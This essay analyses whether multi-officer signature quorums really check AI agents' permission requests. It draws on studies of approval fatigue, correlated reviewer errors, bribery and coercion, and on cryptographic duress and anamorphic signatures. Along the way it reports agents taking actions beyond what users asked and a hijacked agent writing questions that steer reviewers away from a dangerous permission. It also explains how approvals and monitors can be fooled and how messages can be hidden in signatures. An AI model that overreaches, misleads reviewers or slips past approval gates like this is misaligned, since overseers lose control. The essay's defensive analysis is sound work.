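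In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or refuse each of an agent's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Requests and display | Sound requests approved | Bad requests approved | Likelihood ratio |
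|---|---|---|---|
| Coding commands, ordinary prompt (different populations) | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 |
| Office tasks, short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 |
| Simulated day, plain description of each action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |
| Office tasks, instruction, history and combined effect | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 |

Hossain's fuller display roughly doubled the value of an approval, and participants took about twice as long to decide (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16). Most of the improvement probably came from the extra facts. A third group saw the same facts in a chronological log, which gave a ratio of 2.7, and the difference between the log and the fuller display could be due to chance.

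Both studies probably make approvals look more informative than they would be at work. Half of Hossain's requests and more than a third of Yan's were bad, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. On the other hand, some of Yan's participants may have been happy with the extra actions. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

By Anthropic's figures, a refusal gives the auditor more information than an approval does. People refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones, a ratio of about 4.5. A valid 3-of-5 signature doesn't show whether either of the other two officers refused. The approval service should therefore also record refusals, and the auditor should ask to see them.

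### People who look and still miss the problem

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approve or block an agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work, so the overall miss rate is weak evidence of how often office workers would miss them.

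The differences between commands are more useful, because they suggest that players judged many commands by how alarming the words looked. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. That command looks like a routine instruction to run one of the project's own scripts, but the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Players also blocked a harmless command to delete temporary build files 45% of the time.

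The officers could make the same mistake with a policy rule that is called "storage migration access" but opens the backups. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar problem in reports of agents damaging files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. In such cases, the text on the screen is accurate, but the reader cannot learn the consequences of approval from it.

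Expertise helps, but people are poor judges of whether they have checked enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

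Beginners fixed 17% of these defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The company should therefore prioritize knowledge of access control over familiarity with AI when choosing officers to approve a policy change. It should also put little weight on an officer's assurance that they checked the change. A better display can even increase false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) found that a new way of presenting an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their final answers meaningfully more accurate.

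People may also defer to an AI system even when they have the information to correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise wrongly graded 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the right grade, which was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. The experimenters told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

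Teachers reviewed a grade of 5 and chose a new one. When the correct grade was 8, those who thought a colleague had given the 5 were off by 1.4 points on average. The error was 22% larger when they thought an AI system had given it. When the correct grade was 2, the AI label made no significant difference. Megalokonomou says of AI in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The label's effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

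Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey, and no real student was affected. Nobody has shown that company officers would behave the same way, but the result suggests that they might accept a strict-looking security rule proposed by an agent because it looks careful, even if it locks the human administrators out of the backups.

### A quorum that meets twice a year

There is good reason to expect officers who sign twice a year to do better than Anthropic's testers. They can set aside an hour, their own company will suffer if they are wrong, and they will not have just clicked through 50 other requests. But fatigue from earlier prompts explains only a small part of the testers' failure, since about 83% of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Officers who sign so rarely also get little practice at reading policy files, and may never have seen a bad one.

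Search warrants offer some evidence about approvals with serious consequences. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 of Utah judges' reviews of warrant applications between 2017 and 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took less than a minute. Judges eventually approved 98% of the applications. Among approved applications, length had almost no correlation with review time (0.069, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

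The median violent-crime application had 1,190 words, which an average adult would read in five minutes. The median approval in such cases took three minutes and 17 seconds. Judges may read faster than most people and can skip standard passages, but de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges did not read many applications in full. They attribute this mainly to institutional pressures and the nature of warrant review, not to poor judges. Nobody knows how many of the applications the judges should have refused, so the data do not give a likelihood ratio.

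These judges reviewed about two requests a week on average, far more than the company's officers would. They did so during on-call shifts, while also making other urgent decisions. The Utah data therefore show that high stakes do not guarantee a slow reading, but not how a quorum that meets twice a year would behave. That quorum's own records would take too long to answer the question, because if one request in 100 is bad, it will see a bad one about every 50 years.

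### Larger decisions and planted tests

The company could ask the officers to make fewer, larger decisions, such as approving the complete plan for the storage migration instead of each permission the agent needs. They would then see what the permissions do together, and their approval would be evidence about the whole change. Anthropic's figures on rejected plans give some reason to expect that the officers would also pay closer attention.

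However, reducing the number of requests is not enough. Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for the agent, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. This group approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The groups did not see exactly the same requests, because each person's rules determined which ones appeared, but there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. An agent could also hide one harmful rule in a long plan, or split a large change into parts too small to need the quorum's approval.

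The company can measure attention more directly by planting a bad request and seeing which officers refuse it, as Anthropic did. If it also records how often the officers refuse sound requests, it can calculate a likelihood ratio for its own signers. It needs both rates because an officer can pass every test by refusing everything. In the browser game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

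If three officers fail a planted test by signing, the company will have three valid signatures on a harmful policy. In Schrock's scheme, the company could prevent the policy from being used by setting the gate in advance to treat the test's one-time number as already used. It should also give an outside auditor a sealed list of tests beforehand. Otherwise, an insider whose real attack failed could claim it was a test.

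Officers can defeat the tests by warning one another, and a manager who wants good results can plant obvious ones. A quorum that meets twice a year also allows very few tests. At one test a year, five tests take five years, and an officer who catches only 55% of bad requests still has about a 5% chance of catching all five. If there are two real requests a year, a third of the requests the officers see will be tests, so they may come to expect them.

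Tests may also improve attention only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained an error that the automatic checks exposed. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that a test will not do much for a decision made six months later.

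### Questions and reading times

The approval page could ask each officer a question before accepting a signature, such as "Which data could the agent delete after this change that it cannot delete now?" Unlike a click, a correct answer would be evidence that the officer understood that consequence. The officer's device could sign the answer together with the action digest, so the auditor could read it later. In Hossain's study, participants answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly after the conventional prompt and 82% after the fuller display, so such questions do detect differences in understanding.

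An officer could get the answer from a colleague or paste the policy into a chatbot. Whoever writes the questions can also steer attention, so a hijacked agent might ask about the new storage folder and leave out the backups. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1* describes a pilot study in high school computer science classes that tests whether questions written by a compromised agent become a way to attack the person answering them. The company can avoid this risk by having the trusted display generate the questions from the policy. Even then, a correct answer would not show competence, because the general counsel might correctly answer that the agent could delete the backups but not know that a storage migration never requires it.

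A minimum reading time would stop a reflexive click, but it shows only that the request was open for that long. An officer can step away while the time passes, or look at the request for several minutes and miss the problem. In the programming study, participants who missed the defects spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task. Those who fixed them spent 10.8 minutes, but some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

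In Schrock's sample record, the approval expires after fifteen minutes, in which an average reader can get through about 3,500 words. An officer reading at that speed could not finish a longer policy file in time, so the company should circulate long requests in advance or extend the deadline.

Recording how long each officer took to sign takes little effort and gives the auditor some evidence without interrupting anyone. As de Figueiredo and colleagues point out, the time between opening a request and deciding on it is the most a person could have spent reviewing it in that period. If the finance director opened a 1,200-word policy and signed it 20 seconds later, she did not read it in that window. She may have read it the day before in a meeting, so the auditor should ask. If she took 20 minutes, she may have read every line or done other work. An officer who knows about the record can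 wait before signing, so the record is most useful for finding approvals that were too quick.

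## Whether the signers judged independently

Suppose the auditor is satisfied that three officers read and understood the policy change. The company asks for three signatures because one officer may notice what another misses. A second or third review helps only if the officers make different mistakes. If all three relied on the same wrong explanation, or if two signed because the first had, the second and third signatures add little to the first.

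### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group judges better than its members. His jury theorem applies to a group that chooses between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. Each member must have the same chance of being right, and it must be above one half. The members' errors must also be independent, so that learning that one member is right doesn't help you predict whether another is.

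If both conditions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three and 94.2% of the time in a group of five. A 3-of-5 quorum in which all five officers decide is a majority vote, so the theorem applies to it.

Voters' errors can be correlated even in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, explains that voters who never influence each other can still be affected by a common cause, such as a shared witness report, shared training or a noisy room. If one juror gets the case wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too. For Bybit's three executives, the common cause was the web page they all used.

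### How a 3-of-5 rule can do worse than one reviewer

The condition about competence matters as much as the one about independence. Suppose three particular officers must all sign a request, and each independently refuses dangerous requests 13.6% of the time, the rate among the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. All three would approve a dangerous request 64.5% of the time (0.864 × 0.864 × 0.864), so together they would block 35.5% of dangerous requests.

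Now suppose the company asks all five officers, needs any three signatures and ignores refusals. Three officers can approve the request even if the other two refuse, so it is blocked only if at least three refuse. The chance of that is 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for a single reviewer.

The table compares five rules. It assumes that each officer refuses 3% of sound requests, the rate at which Claude Code's users refused ordinary prompts. As before, the two rates come from different groups of people, so the figures are only illustrative.

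| Rule | Dangerous requests stopped | Sound requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Three named officers, all of whom must sign | 35.5% | 8.7% |
| Any three of five, refusals ignored | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| All five asked, two refusals stop the request | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| All five asked, one refusal stops the request | 51.9% | 14.1% |

At these rates, a valid 3-of-5 signature gives the auditor less evidence than one officer's approval would. The signature's likelihood ratio is 1.02, compared with 1.12 for the officer's approval.

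Overall accuracy hides this problem when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 100 is dangerous, the single reviewer makes the right decision 96.2% of the time and the five officers 99.0%, but a program that approved everything would also be right 99% of the time. To rule out such cases, a stricter version of the theorem requires each member to be right more than half the time both when the request is sound and when it is dangerous. Officers who each refuse only 13.6% of dangerous requests fall far short of that requirement, and a majority vote makes the group even more likely than a single officer to approve a dangerous request.

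The 3-of-5 rule does help when officers are careful. If each officer misses 20% of dangerous requests, the rule lets through only 5.8%. The company therefore needs to know roughly how often its officers miss such requests before it can tell whether the rule helps.

In the policy example, while the general counsel and the head of operations are out of reach, all three remaining signers must sign, so any one of them can stop the change. That protection ends when the counsel's flight lands, because whoever wants the change can then ask the counsel for the missing signature.

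### What a common cause does to three careful officers

Suppose the company requires three particular officers to sign, and each misses a dangerous request 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Suppose a common cause, such as a shared briefing, determines the officers' judgments in half the cases. In those cases all three are wrong together 20% of the time and right together the other 80%. In the other half they judge independently. The chance that all three miss the danger is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8%, or 10.4%, which is 13 times the earlier 0.8%. Each officer is still right 80% of the time, so the change would not show up in any individual's record.

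Two officers with independent errors would protect the company better than these three, because both would miss the danger only 4% of the time. Adding signers barely helps, since even if five signatures were required, all five signers would miss the danger 10.0% of the time. Reducing the influence of the common cause helps much more. If the common cause decided one case in ten, all three officers would miss the danger 2.7% of the time.

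Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence condition often fails in courtrooms and expert panels because the members all judge from the same evidence. If a briefing misleads all its readers in 5% of cases, a quorum that relies on it will be wrong in those cases, however many people sign.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's independence and competence conditions are hard to satisfy together. One can make the errors independent by considering only cases with the same briefing, screen and deadline. But some of those briefings will be misleading, and people who receive a misleading briefing are usually wrong more than half the time, so the competence condition fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann prefer a weaker theorem, which assumes that people are competent in most circumstances but not all. Under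 that theorem, larger groups are still more reliable but never become infallible.

The company could look for common causes by giving three officers the same 50 invented policy changes, all dangerous in ways that are hard to see, and asking each for a separate decision. If each officer independently missed 20% of the dangers, all three would probably miss the same one in at most one of the 50 cases. If a common cause decided half the cases, all three would miss about five. As with planted tests, the company would need to include some safe changes too.

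### Officers who consult the same AI adviser

An AI model that several officers consult is a common cause of their errors, even if it is better at the task than they are. Suppose three officers must all approve a request, each alone misses 20% of dangerous requests, and the model misses 10%. If the officers judge independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of dangerous requests. If they all follow the model, each officer will miss half as many as before, but all three will miss the same 10%. The quorum is then more than 12 times as likely to approve a dangerous request.

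Officers would not follow a model every time, and the harm depends on how often they do. The Greek teachers corrected a harsh grade less fully when they thought an AI system had given it. This is a concern because a label that moves many people in the same direction makes their errors similar. But each teacher worked alone on one exercise, so the experiment did not measure how the label would affect a group's decision.

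Giving officers different models would help only if the models make different mistakes, and models from two companies may share much of their training text. Changing the model is also a poor substitute for showing it the action itself. The models that Kodathala and colleagues tested missed most mismatches when given only the agent's description. An adviser built on the same model as the agent seems especially risky because it may make the same mistake.

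An officer can get some of the model's benefit with fewer drawbacks by deciding first and consulting it afterwards. The officer can then refuse if the model points out a danger, but an officer who has already seen a danger should still refuse even if the model finds nothing wrong. Consulting the model this way can only add refusals. In the example, all three officers and the model would have to miss the danger, which would happen 0.08% of the time if the model's errors were independent of theirs.

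### Double checks in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have used a two-person rule under which a second nurse must check the dose before the first gives certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose she calculated.

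Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these, but did so independently for only 36, or 1.0%. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

Required double checks, nearly all of them primed, did not measurably reduce errors compared with single checks. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the statistical uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Only 36 checks were independent, far too few to show whether independence would have helped. Double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

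When policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The checks may not have caused the whole difference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that nurses in this study were more likely to choose a double check when they were not multitasking. A nurse doing one thing at a time may make fewer errors anyway. People may also check more seriously when they have asked for the check themselves.

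Other studies do not settle whether double-checking works. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 of them in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no effect, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

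The 2026 review by Zhao and colleagues covers 14 studies of what makes nurses follow double-checking rules. In one, an American rehabilitation hospital gave nurses small stickers for the second nurse to sign. Over about four weeks, documented double checks of insulin doses rose from 35% to 72%. This shows that more second nurses signed, but not whether they worked out the dose themselves. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed most steps of the double-checking procedure more than 90% of the time. The step they skipped most often was independently checking the dose calculation, which they did in fewer than a third of cases.

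Second checkers can catch errors. A children's hospital in the United States added a two-person check of drug pump programming to a pause that staff already took before each procedure. The share of cases with a check rose from none to 90%, and the checkers caught four programming errors before the drugs reached a patient. In a Malaysian unit for newborns, second checks of dose calculations fell from 79% to 5% after a training programme and new written rules. Nurses had trouble finding a free colleague and did not like to interrupt one.

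The choice of checker also matters. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) found that in three English children's units, less experienced staff did much of the prescribing and verification while more experienced nurses gave the medicines. Something similar could easily happen in a company if busy executives hand their reviews to junior staff.

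An officer who opens the approval page and sees that the chief technology officer has already signed is like the primed nurse. Some protocols make this hard to avoid. In Dalugoda's joint approval scheme, the second person has to sign after the first and will probably know that the first has signed.

### The "four-eyes" rule and bribery

Organizations also use a second approver, under the four-eyes rule, to prevent corruption. They hope that someone who could bribe one official will fail to bribe two. Economists have tested this with games played for money, and their results conflict.

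Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants in Munich play a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. The neutrally worded instructions did not mention bribes. The briber could send money to an official, who could accept it and then decide whether to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public's loss fell on other participants in some sessions and on a donation to Doctors Without Borders in others.

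Officials deciding alone completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Officials in pairs first decided separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal. Pairs still completed it 47% of the time when each official received a full bribe, and 42% when they split one.

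If two officials had decided independently, each agreeing 25% of the time, they would have completed about 6% of the deals. The observed rate was higher, which shows how far the pairs were from deciding independently. Schikora's analysis of the messages found that arguments about profit displaced arguments about the public. The game rewarded players who could keep a profitable relationship going for ten rounds, and pairs did this better than individuals. Officers who approve a change twice a year have less opportunity to build such a relationship with a briber.

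*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering bribes or taking them. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups.

Two later experiments were more favourable to the rule. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) required two people on the briber's side to take part, which made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that the rule significantly reduced corruption because it made the outcome of a bribe less certain. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would accept.

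These experiments do not show that a second approver generally prevents or encourages corruption. Fan's result suggests that a second approver protects the company partly because an outsider cannot predict what the approver will do. Schikora's result gives a reason to be wary of letting approvers negotiate an agreement in private.

### Shared responsibility

Other people's involvement can change a decision even when nobody communicates. *Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017) tested this with 197 students in Spain. A sender chose between two messages to a receiver. One led to €10 for everyone, while the other left the receiver with €3 and paid the sender more. Some games had a single sender. Others had two, who could not communicate, and the harmful message went out only if both chose it.

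The researchers measured how much extra money each sender needed before choosing the harmful message. Senders with a partner needed €1.40 less on average than senders who decided alone, a large difference given that the average across both games was €3.28. They also reported less guilt. When the second person received the same money but had no say in the decision, senders behaved much as they did alone. *Shifting normative beliefs*, a later article by the same researchers, reports that a second sender made the harmful choice seem more acceptable to everyone, including the receivers.

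A quorum has the same structure, because each officer knows that the change needs others' agreement. Hiding the officers' decisions from one another would not remove this effect, since Behnk's senders could not see each other's choices either. The experiment measured willingness to harm someone for money, which is different from reading a policy carelessly. Still, Zhao and colleagues warn that double-checking can weaken each nurse's attention when responsibilities are unclear.

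The company could make each officer responsible for one question. The head of security might have to state which data the agent could reach, and the finance director what a mistake would cost. Each officer would then have a task that nobody else will do, but only one person would check each point. A second officer should therefore answer the most dangerous questions separately.

### Sagan's argument against redundancy

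In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined proposals to hire more guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that adding people as backups can backfire because one error can disable several guards at once, guards may do less because they count on their colleagues, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. The company would be making this last mistake if it gave its agent broader powers because five officers were watching it.

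Sagan illustrated the second problem with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on that assumption. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force improves until it has five guards, then gradually declines to about 70% effectiveness with 15 guards. With five guards, total effectiveness is about 56% in Sagan's version and 92% in Bunn's. Bunn noted that no public data showed which was closer to the truth. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated all three of Sagan's problems in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two, but a simulation cannot supply the missing data.

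The same kind of calculation shows how much signers can relax before a quorum protects the company less well than a lone officer. If all three must sign, three independent officers can each miss 58% of dangerous requests and still do as well as a lone officer who misses 20%. If a common cause decides half the cases, that break-even rate falls to just over 35%. Shirking and common causes are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone.

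Bunn also noted that a larger force makes some protections possible, including two-person rules, which need extra people. He recommended using mock attacks to measure the effect of size. The company could similarly tell officers in some planted tests that they are the only reviewer and in others that four colleagues are also reviewing, then compare how often they catch the danger.

### Separate briefings and sealed first judgments

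Separate briefings address the influences that officers share before any of them decides. One officer could read the policy file itself, another could compare it with the original work order for the storage migration, and a third could ask an engineer to try the new permissions on a copy of the system. A false sentence in the agent's summary would then mislead at most the officers who relied on it. But each officer would see only part of the evidence, so one who has only the work order may not know that the new rules allow access to the backups.

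Each officer seals a decision and a short reason before learning what the others think, which prevents the officers from influencing one another's first judgments. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend that a second nurse work from the original prescription before looking at the first nurse's result.

The approval service could simply hide the answers until all of them have arrived, but then the officers would have to trust its operator not to leak them. They can avoid this with hashes:

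1. Each officer's device hashes the decision, the reason and a fresh random number, and sends only the hash.
2. When all the hashes have arrived or a deadline has passed, the devices reveal what they hashed.
3. Everyone checks the revealed answers against the hashes, so nobody can change a decision after seeing the others.

The random number stops a colleague from hashing likely answers and looking for a match. Two officers can still talk on the phone before they answer, and both may have been misled by the same false briefing.

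### Discussion and refusals that count

Keeping officers apart can prevent one of them from sharing something the others need to know. At the testers' rates, at least one of five officers would refuse a dangerous request 51.9% of the time, but a 3-of-5 rule that ignores refusals would block it only 2.0% of the time. About half of all dangerous requests would therefore go ahead despite a refusal. If the officers could talk, the one who refused could tell the others "this opens the backups", which they could check in a minute.

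Discussion works best for facts that are hard to notice but easy to confirm, though it can spread errors as easily as warnings. It is less reliable for deciding how much risk to accept, because a confident or senior officer can win the argument without being right.

The company can get much of both benefits by collecting sealed judgments first and holding a discussion only if someone refuses. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar design for hospital software, in which two nurses enter a calculation separately and the system flags any difference for them to resolve. After the discussion, the officers would decide again, and the gate would still require three signatures.

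The officials in Schikora's game also decided separately at first, and many pairs still ended in a corrupt deal. This shows that a sealed first decision is not enough if it is not recorded, so the company should keep the first judgments with the final signatures.

A refusal should have some effect on the gate, but at the rates in the table, giving each of five officers a permanent veto would stop 14.1% of sound requests. If a single refusal only delays the change until the officers have met, a quorum with two sound requests a year would hold an unnecessary meeting about once every three and a half years. A quorum with 20 requests a week would hold nearly three such meetings a week, and its officers would soon look for ways around them, so requiring two refusals would make more sense for routine requests.

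If the records show that two officers first refused the policy change and then signed it, the auditor should ask what changed their minds. A test showing that the agent could no longer reach the backups would be a good reason. If they learned at the meeting only that the other three had approved, their signatures add almost nothing to the first three.

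## Whether the signers were free to refuse

Three officers can read the policy change, recognize the danger independently and still sign because they are afraid to refuse. Kidnappers may have threatened the finance director's family, a court may have ordered her to sign, or the chief executive may have hinted that her job depends on it. She may also have taken a bribe. With a quorum, anyone applying pressure has to reach several signers, which is hard for a kidnapper but much easier for someone who employs them all.

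### Physical attacks on key holders

On 8 January 2026, five men seeking an access code for cryptocurrency held a couple and their three children in their home near Le Mans, France, for 40 minutes (Loupia, 2026, *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto*). People in the industry call such crimes "wrench attacks" because a thief who can threaten someone with a wrench doesn't need to break the cryptography.

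CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* documents 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. CertiK counted another 52 in the first half of 2026, 39 of them in Europe, according to The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' persist as total climbs to 52* (2026). In August, Muncaster's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026) reported that Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, estimated thieves had taken $30 million so far that year. The figure was $107 million with failed attempts included. Chainalysis covers only reported attacks and thinks its totals are probably too low, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). *Dans l'enfer des cryptorapts*, by the broadcaster RTL, reports 147 kidnappings and attempted kidnappings in France alone since 2023.

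These criminals wanted money they could move instantly and irreversibly. An approved policy file is harder to sell. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how likely anyone is to attack the company's officers, though they do show that attackers who want a key will threaten the holder's children.

Under the 3-of-5 rule, attackers who want to hold every signer they need must seize three officers before anyone notices that one is missing. That is difficult if the officers live in different cities and easy if they all attend the same dinner. Attackers could instead hold one officer and phone two others, demanding their signatures in return for her release. Those two would probably sign even though they were in no physical danger themselves.

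### Courts, bribes and superiors

A government can put legal pressure on every holder in its jurisdiction. If no country has jurisdiction over more than two of the five officers, no single country's courts can compel a 3-of-5 signature. The courts where the company is based might still order it to enrol new holders. An officer may be right to obey a lawful order, but the auditor should then report that she complied with an order, not that she chose to approve the change.

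A briber has to find three willing officers, and each approach risks exposure. If each officer had a 30% chance of reporting the offer, three approaches would go unreported 34% of the time, compared with 70% for one. The laboratory experiments on the four-eyes rule have produced conflicting results on whether a second approver reduces bribery. A bribed officer is free to refuse but doesn't want to, so a system that lets unwilling signers call for help will not expose her.

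A quorum gives the least protection against a superior, who can pressure all five officers with one email. If each officer had a 30% chance of giving in, independently of the others, at least three of the five would give in 16% of the time. If each had a 60% chance, at least three would give in 68% of the time, so pressure would succeed more often against the quorum than against a single officer. The officers' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because someone who has watched two colleagues give in has less reason to hold out. A leader could use a compliant quorum to make a seizure of power look properly approved.

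### Why a visible alarm fails

The company could give each officer a second key to use only under threat, and configure the gate to raise an alarm when that key is used. But the gate needs a list of the alarm keys. A coercer who obtains the list, or who checks the signature against the officer's normal public key, will know which key she used. Adding a code word to the signed statement has the same defect.

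A coercer may also know how the system works and demand the officer's PINs, keys and stored data. A useful duress signal therefore has to look like an ordinary valid signature even to someone who has every secret the officer admits to having.

### Fake signatures that only one party can recognize

Fraser, Garms and Quaglia, in *On the Incoercibility of Digital Signatures*, describe signatures that meet this requirement. They rely on an authenticator, a trusted party who can distinguish a freely given signature from a coerced one. In their most secure version, the finance director's signature would work as follows:

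1. The authenticator publishes a key for deniable encryption. Only the authenticator can decrypt what people encrypt with this key, but a sender can later produce false random numbers that make the encrypted text appear to contain something else.
2. At enrolment, the finance director's device creates an ordinary signing key and a random secret string. It encrypts the string for the authenticator and includes the result in her public key.
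3. When she signs freely, the device hashes the message together with the secret string and encrypts the hash for the authenticator. It then uses her ordinary key to sign the message and the encrypted hash together.
4. When someone coerces her, the device does the same with a false string. The ordinary signature is still valid, so the coercer's checks succeed.
5. If the coercer demands her secrets, she hands over her signing key, the false string and false random numbers. These make her public key appear to contain the false string.
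6. The authenticator decrypts the true string from her public key, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the signature. A mismatch reveals the coercion.

The authenticator cannot sign in the signer's name because it doesn't have her signing key. A coercer who has her signing key and the false string cannot make a signature that the authenticator will accept. The authenticator would also reject a signature from a thief who copied only the signing key. All of this depends on her keeping the true string somewhere the coercer will not find it.

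Fraser and colleagues prove that no such scheme can work if the coercer chooses the random numbers that create the signer's keys, because the coercer can use the same numbers to create the keys too. If the resulting public key differs from the one she enrols, the coercer knows she cheated. If it matches, the coercer has the true string and can make signatures that the authenticator will accept. The authenticator can prevent this by contributing a secret number when she enrols, which the company could arrange at the witnessed enrolment meeting.

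In practice, the coercer may also notice that the action they demanded was never carried out. Fraser and colleagues consider their signatures unsuitable for money transfers, because a coercer who never receives the money will realize that the signer raised an alarm. The signatures work better when the authenticator can give another reason for the outcome. In one of their examples, a member of an organization forces a colleague to endorse him for a post, and the person making the appointment secretly learns of the coercion and chooses someone else.

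The policy change is more like the money transfer, because a coercer can check whether the agent has gained access to the backups. The company would have some protection if its gate delayed every such change for two days and sometimes rejected one without giving a reason.

### Messages hidden in the randomness of signing

A signer can also hide a message in an ordinary signature. Cryptographers call this an anamorphic signature. Since the response in a Schnorr signature is r + c × s, anyone who knows the private key s can subtract c × s and recover the nonce r. In the earlier toy example, the response was 6, the challenge 5 and the key 7, so the nonce was 6 − 35, which is 4 modulo 11. The signer could have chosen 4 because it was an encrypted message, though it would look like a random number to everyone else.

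This method requires the recipient to have the signer's private key, which is a bad idea for an approval system. In a second method, the device keeps signing the same message until the signature fits an agreed pattern. For a duress signal, the officer and the recipient could share a secret and use it to hash each signature. A hash ending in 16 agreed bits would mean "I am under threat". The device would need about 65,000 attempts on average, and about one ordinary signature in 65,000 would cause a false alarm. A program could easily make that many attempts, but the method would be impractical with a hardware token that the officer must touch for each signature.

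*When Threshold Meets Anamorphic Signatures* (Chu, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that a signer can hide a message in signatures so that several recipients must cooperate to read it. This works even against a "dictator" who knows everyone's keys, because the dictator doesn't know who belongs to the receiving group. In the paper's example, the group has 192 members in a population of about a million, and a 512-bit message takes 64 signatures. A company with five officers is far too small to hide a group this way, so its officers would need a shared secret.

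Their negative result matters more for a quorum. One signer cannot reliably hide a message in a signature made with FROST or three similar schemes if the dictator controls another signer. This holds when the quorum has exactly the threshold number of signers and the dictator's device sends its random contribution after seeing the others'. The device can otherwise follow the rules. In the toy example, an officer's device might choose the nonce 1 to represent a message. If the other device then adds a random number from 0 to 10, every total modulo 11 is equally likely, so the message is lost. The officer could refuse to release signatures that come out wrong, but even with only two possible messages, at least one would come out wrong at least half the time, and the dictator would soon notice the failed attempts.

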